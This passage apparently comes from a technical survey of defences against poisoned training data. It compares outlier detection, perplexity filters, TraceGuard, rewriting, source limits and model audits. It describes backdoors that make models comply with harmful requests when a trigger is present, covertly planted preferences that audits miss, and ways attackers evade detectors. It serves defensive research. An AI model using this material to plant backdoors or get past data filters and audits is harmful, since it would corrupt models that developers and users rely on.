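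The outlier methods with the most detailed results come from related fields. Two, local density and a filter called TraceGuard, deal with images and their captions. The third, chunk-by-chunk perplexity, deals with systems that look up documents while answering questions. None of the three studies tested pretraining a language model on text.

### Local density

Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) teaches a model to match images with captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in 0.01% to 0.1% of about 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web. They trained a CLIP model on the poisoned data and compared its representation of each image with those of images in a random batch of 2,048.

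For an image q, let d(q) be the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbor in the batch. One of their scores averages the ratio

d(q) / d(o)

over those 16 neighbors o. A score near 1 means that the area around q is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbors. If d(q) is 30 and every neighbor has a value of 15, the score is 2.

A local score, the ratio of a document's neighbor distance to that of its neighbors, could help when the baseline mixes human and machine-written text. Suppose human documents typically lie 20 units from their 16th neighbor and machine-written documents lie 10 units from theirs. A single distance cut-off would flag mostly human documents, but the ratio would be close to 1 for both groups. This advantage would disappear if human text became so rare that most of a human document's neighbors were machine-written.

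With the image model ResNet-50, the local score ranked poisoned images above clean ones at least 97% of the time for all ten attacks. An older detector, which flags the items a model learns most easily, did so 28% to 64% of the time. At a setting that caught 95% of the poison, the local score flagged less than 0.5% of clean images for seven of nine attacks, and 4% and 11% for the other two. The false-positive rate depended heavily on the image model. For a simple patch trigger, it was 0.25% with ResNet-50 and 23% with ViT-B/16.

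The researchers then removed the top 10% of pairs by a closely related score and retrained the model. The success rates of seven of nine attacks fell from 67% or more to below 1%, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than one percentage point. Some of the removed pairs were junk, such as placeholders for missing images.

In the work of Koh and colleagues, poisoned items evaded detection by serving as each other's neighbors. Random batches make this harder. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image usually has only clean neighbors. At 10% poison, a batch contains about 205, and the AUC fell to 0.63 but rose again when the researchers increased the number of neighbors from 16 to 256. Isolation doesn't fully explain why detection works, however, because detection was still nearly perfect at 5% poison.

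### Other uses of perplexity

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that retrieve documents from a database before answering. An attacker can add false documents to the database to change particular answers. For each question, the paper's method retrieves 15 documents instead of the usual five, splits each in half and computes the log-perplexity of both halves, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. It removes a document if the two values differ unusually much or if either is unusually high, with thresholds taken from 1,000 random documents. It also removes documents that are suspiciously similar to the question.

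Comparing a document's two halves measures the document against itself, so a human document that is surprising throughout can pass this part of the test even if most other documents are machine-written. The rule about a single surprising half still depends on the rest of the database.

The table shows the share of poisoned documents that each version missed under the strongest standard attack in the study.

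| Question collection | Perplexity of whole document | Perplexity of halves | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% | 11% | 4% |
| MS MARCO | 42% | 35% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 59% | 30% | 6% |

The whole-document filter also removed 40% to 70% of clean documents, compared with 3% to 10% for the full method. These reported false-positive rates are not fully consistent, however. The full method removes any document that fails at least one rule, so adding the similarity rule cannot reduce false positives. But on Natural Questions, the reported rate was 2.8% for the full method and 4.3% for the perplexity rules alone.

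The full method still missed only 5% to 7% of the poison after GPT-4 rewrote it to read naturally. The similarity rule probably helped, but it has no counterpart in pretraining because there is no question to compare a document with. The study also included databases with machine-written text, but these had only 5,000 rewritten documents among millions.

Scoring a long document in halves does not expose one odd word, because each half is still too long. In the earlier example, adding "cf" to a 500-word document raised its perplexity from 6.3 to about 6.5. Scoring only the half containing "cf" would give 6.6, while scoring a ten-word window around it would give about 17.

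Another option is to look for text that is too predictable. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poison hidden in data meant to improve benchmark scores had lower median perplexity than clean data on all three tasks. A filter for high perplexity caught at most 2.8% of the poison at a 5% false-positive rate. Flagging low perplexity instead would give AUCs of 0.59, 0.90 and 0.92. The AUCs would be 0.97 to 1.00 if the filter ranked examples by how well a model predicted them after two passes of training on poisoned data.

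A defender would have to know in advance which direction to check. The older detector that did poorly on CLIP also looks for items the model predicts unusually well. This clue becomes less useful when the clean text is machine-written too.

### Several rankings at once

To be effective, poisoned examples have to push a model in a common direction, which may leave shared patterns in the data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses six measurements of image-caption pairs to look for such patterns. Some compare the pairs closest to an item by image with those closest by text. Others measure how often a phrase recurs, or whether deleting it makes a caption more like those of similar images.

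TraceGuard combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It uses the counts to decide how much data to remove, then adjusts the selection, for instance by looking for phrases that suspicious examples share but the rest of the corpus rarely contains. The defender does not need to know which attack was used or what share of the data is poisoned.

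Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After retraining, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 set-ups.

In one set-up, attack success stayed above 90% even after TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison. The method also missed one backdoor's poison at all four tested rates below 5%, a serious limitation for web data, where poison may be far rarer. When an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of another attack, detection fell from 100% to 13%. Shared openings and templates in machine-written text might also make repeated phrases a weaker sign of poison.

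Li and colleagues also tested a detector called Detect-CLIP, apparently the local-density method of Huang and colleagues. It caught only 7.4% of the poison on average, and 4.8% when the trigger was a patch. This is possibly because Li and colleagues assumed the defender filters the data before training, whereas Huang and colleagues first trained a model on the poisoned data, which can make the trigger prominent in the model's representations.

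### A separate baseline for each source

A developer could divide a corpus by website, generator or type of text, measure the spread of scores in each group, and flag the top 1% of each. In the invented perplexity example, the thresholds are 4.53 for human text and 3.77 for machine-written text. If the corpus is 80% machine-written and crude poison is spread evenly across it, detection rises from 87% to 92%. The share of human documents flagged falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of machine-written documents flagged rises from almost none to 1%. Detection of fluent poison is still no better than 1%.

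These gains depend on correct labels. If the developer sorted the same corpus with a detector that caught 72.5% of machine-written text and mislabeled 4.5% of human text as machine-written, the filter would flag about 3.4% of human documents. It would flag about 30% of the mislabeled human documents, because it would apply the machine-written threshold to them.

Separate baselines can also leave some groups with little protection. In the example, the standard filter flagged 18% of dialect text. A baseline fitted to that dialect would reduce this to 1%, but would catch only 5% of crude poison placed among the dialect documents. Small groups are also vulnerable because an attacker who controls most of a group controls its baseline.

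A biased generator has the same effect on a larger scale, because the generator's bias is part of the normal range in a baseline fitted to its text. The developer would still have to compare that generator with others.

Related experiments support using more than one baseline. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a watermark threshold based on one model's unmarked text wrongly flagged 0.9% of that text but 4.7% of human text. Using the strictest threshold from four sources kept false alarms near 1% for all of them but modestly reduced detection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) compared detectors of poisoned documents in retrieval systems. A keyword detector's performance differed 40-fold between a general fact-checking collection and one about computer security, where words associated with attacks are common.

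The most direct evidence for screening each source separately comes from TraceGuard's tests on data without poison. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source collections but 20% of the data in a mixture of sources. This suggests that separate screening can discard less clean data, but the tests do not show whether it would also catch more poison.

### Checking the content

A content check tests whether a document is correct instead of whether it is unusual. Such checks could help detect the output of tools such as Poison Fountain, which is fluent but contains deliberate errors, but simple ones found little. Among Python files that used the standard library, Zhang and colleagues found nonexistent names in 3.4% of Poison Fountain files and 3.8% of ordinary ones, so deleting files with nonexistent names would not reduce the share of poison.

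Most of the errors were harder to find. Of the code documents that people reviewed, 57.9% misused a real function and 56.7% contained broken logic. Running a program can reveal a crash, but a program with two swapped branches may run normally and give the wrong answer. Finding that error requires a test that specifies the correct result, and much web code has no such test. Tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

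The available references also limit fact-checking. False facts appeared in 41.8% of the reviewed text documents. A reference database could expose an invented baseball team, but it might also lack a real team founded last month. Language models were not a reliable substitute for the human reviewers.

A language model can be much better at flagging affected examples when it is told exactly what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tested this on two schemes that hid answers to multiple-choice questions in harmless-looking replies. Given a description of each scheme, the model flagged all 1,035 affected examples and none of 1,035 clean ones. But a similar description had helped little with the researchers' own covertly biased data.

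### Rewriting documents

Rewriting is meant to remove poison without first finding it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used a language model to rewrite fine-tuning data that contained one of five backdoors. Each backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In their main method, the rewriter also received harmless examples similar to the text it was rewriting.

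The table shows attack success averaged over the five backdoors and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The times are for one backdoor and one 8-billion-parameter model, and include rewriting, training and use.

| Defense | Attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
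| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CLEANGEN, which replaces suspicious words in the model's output | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

The backdoors still worked almost a third of the time after the best rewriting. Halloran and Bhatt proved that, under their assumptions, harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof does not quantify the increase.

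Rewriting was less reliable against a hidden preference. Draganov and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 were similar to those described earlier for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Compared with random deletion, rewriting every answer reduced how often GPT-4.1 named the preferred subject from 64% to 44% for Catholicism, from 80% to 60% for Reagan and from 33% to 8% for Stalin. For the United Kingdom, the rate fell only from 50% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

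Rewriting also makes the whole dataset machine-written, and a rewriter with an unwanted trait could spread that trait to every document. Rewriting doesn't necessarily correct false statements either, because a faithful rewrite preserves the original meaning.

### Limiting each source

A source limit caps how much text any one website, contributor or generator can supply. If an attack requires 250 documents and a developer accepts at most ten from each website, the attacker needs at least 25 websites. Huang and colleagues cite estimates that poisoning 0.01% of a web dataset could cost $10, while poisoning 0.1% could cost $10,000. A limit could therefore make some attacks much more expensive.

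Limits on how much text is taken from each website are easier to evade when the same poison can appear on many sites, as Poison Fountain's output can. Strict limits would also discard most of the text from large, useful sites.

Limiting each generator's share of the data addresses a different problem, hidden preferences. The preferences that Draganov and colleagues studied depended on the biased share of the data, so limiting a biased generator to 10% of a mix should weaken its influence. The type of text also matters. The model named the preferred subject more than half the time when trained on 5,000 biased answers to open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when the prompts were less open-ended. A developer might therefore need a separate limit for open-ended text. Clarke and colleagues found that dilution can also backfire.

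Blocking known sources is a simpler measure. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three poisoning or crawler-trapping services in the first half of 2026. Reddit users had publicly disclosed the addresses of all three services, so a developer could have excluded these documents without analyzing their text.

### Auditing the trained model

An audit checks for changes in the model's behavior, so it does not depend on how the training text reads. Draganov and colleagues took models trained on covertly biased data and asked them a few direct questions, such as what their favorite thing was and where their loyalties lay. Another model judged whether the answers suggested something was wrong.

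The audit covered models with a simple preference for Ronald Reagan and models with a conditional preference for Catholicism, which appeared when a prompt concerned Reagan. The table shows how often the judge raised a concern.

| Audited model | Simple preference | Conditional preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
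| Gemma 3 without poison | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions exposed every simple case but also raised false alarms. The judge was less successful, recognizing the simple preference as biased sentiment in 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. For the conditional models, it never identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The direct questions did not mention Reagan, so they were unlikely to trigger the conditional behavior.

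Longer automated audits did not solve this. In one, called Petri, a model questioned the suspect model over several turns. Under the default instructions, models with simple preferences and models with conditional ones both scored 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, while the clean model scored 6.4. Asking the models to complete phrases such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results for simple preferences and did little to reveal conditional ones.

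Auditors could try many possible triggers, but not every phrase. Testing a small model first would save money but might miss problems that appear in larger models. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on data favoring 30 different public figures, and more of the preferences transferred to the largest model than to the smaller two.

### Costs and coverage

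Repairs that run a language model over a corpus need more compute as the corpus grows. Seo and colleagues' perplexity filter took 216 GPU hours for 6 billion tokens. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 360,000. Scoring documents in halves would take about as much compute.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. Reading a corpus once with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 3% of the computation needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on it. Rewriting the corpus would take at least 5%, and more in practice, because models generate text less efficiently than they read it. Developers who already rephrase trillions of tokens would need little extra computation.

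| Repair | Main assumption | Cost for trillions of tokens | Poison it may address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local density | Poison lies apart from its neighbors | A trained model and a representation of every document | Rare, distinctive triggers |
| Perplexity of halves | Odd wording fills much of one half | About the same as ordinary perplexity | Crude poison in short documents |
| TraceGuard | Poison is common enough to show shared patterns | Neighbor searches across the corpus; timed on up to 600,000 examples | Repeated patterns in image-caption data |
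| Separate baselines | Source labels are reliable and each source is mostly clean | Little beyond scoring, if labels exist | Crude poison in mixed corpora |
| Content checks | A test or reference gives the right answer | About 3% of training for the model above; running code costs extra | False facts and faulty code |
| Rewriting | The rewriter is sound and removes the harmful signal | At least 5% of training for the model above | Triggers, explicit harm and some hidden preferences |
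| Source limits | Attackers cannot cheaply obtain many sources | Little computation, but some useful text lost | Poison or bias concentrated in one source |
| Model audits | The auditor's questions bring out the behavior | Small, unless a failure requires retraining | Broad, unconditional changes in behavior |
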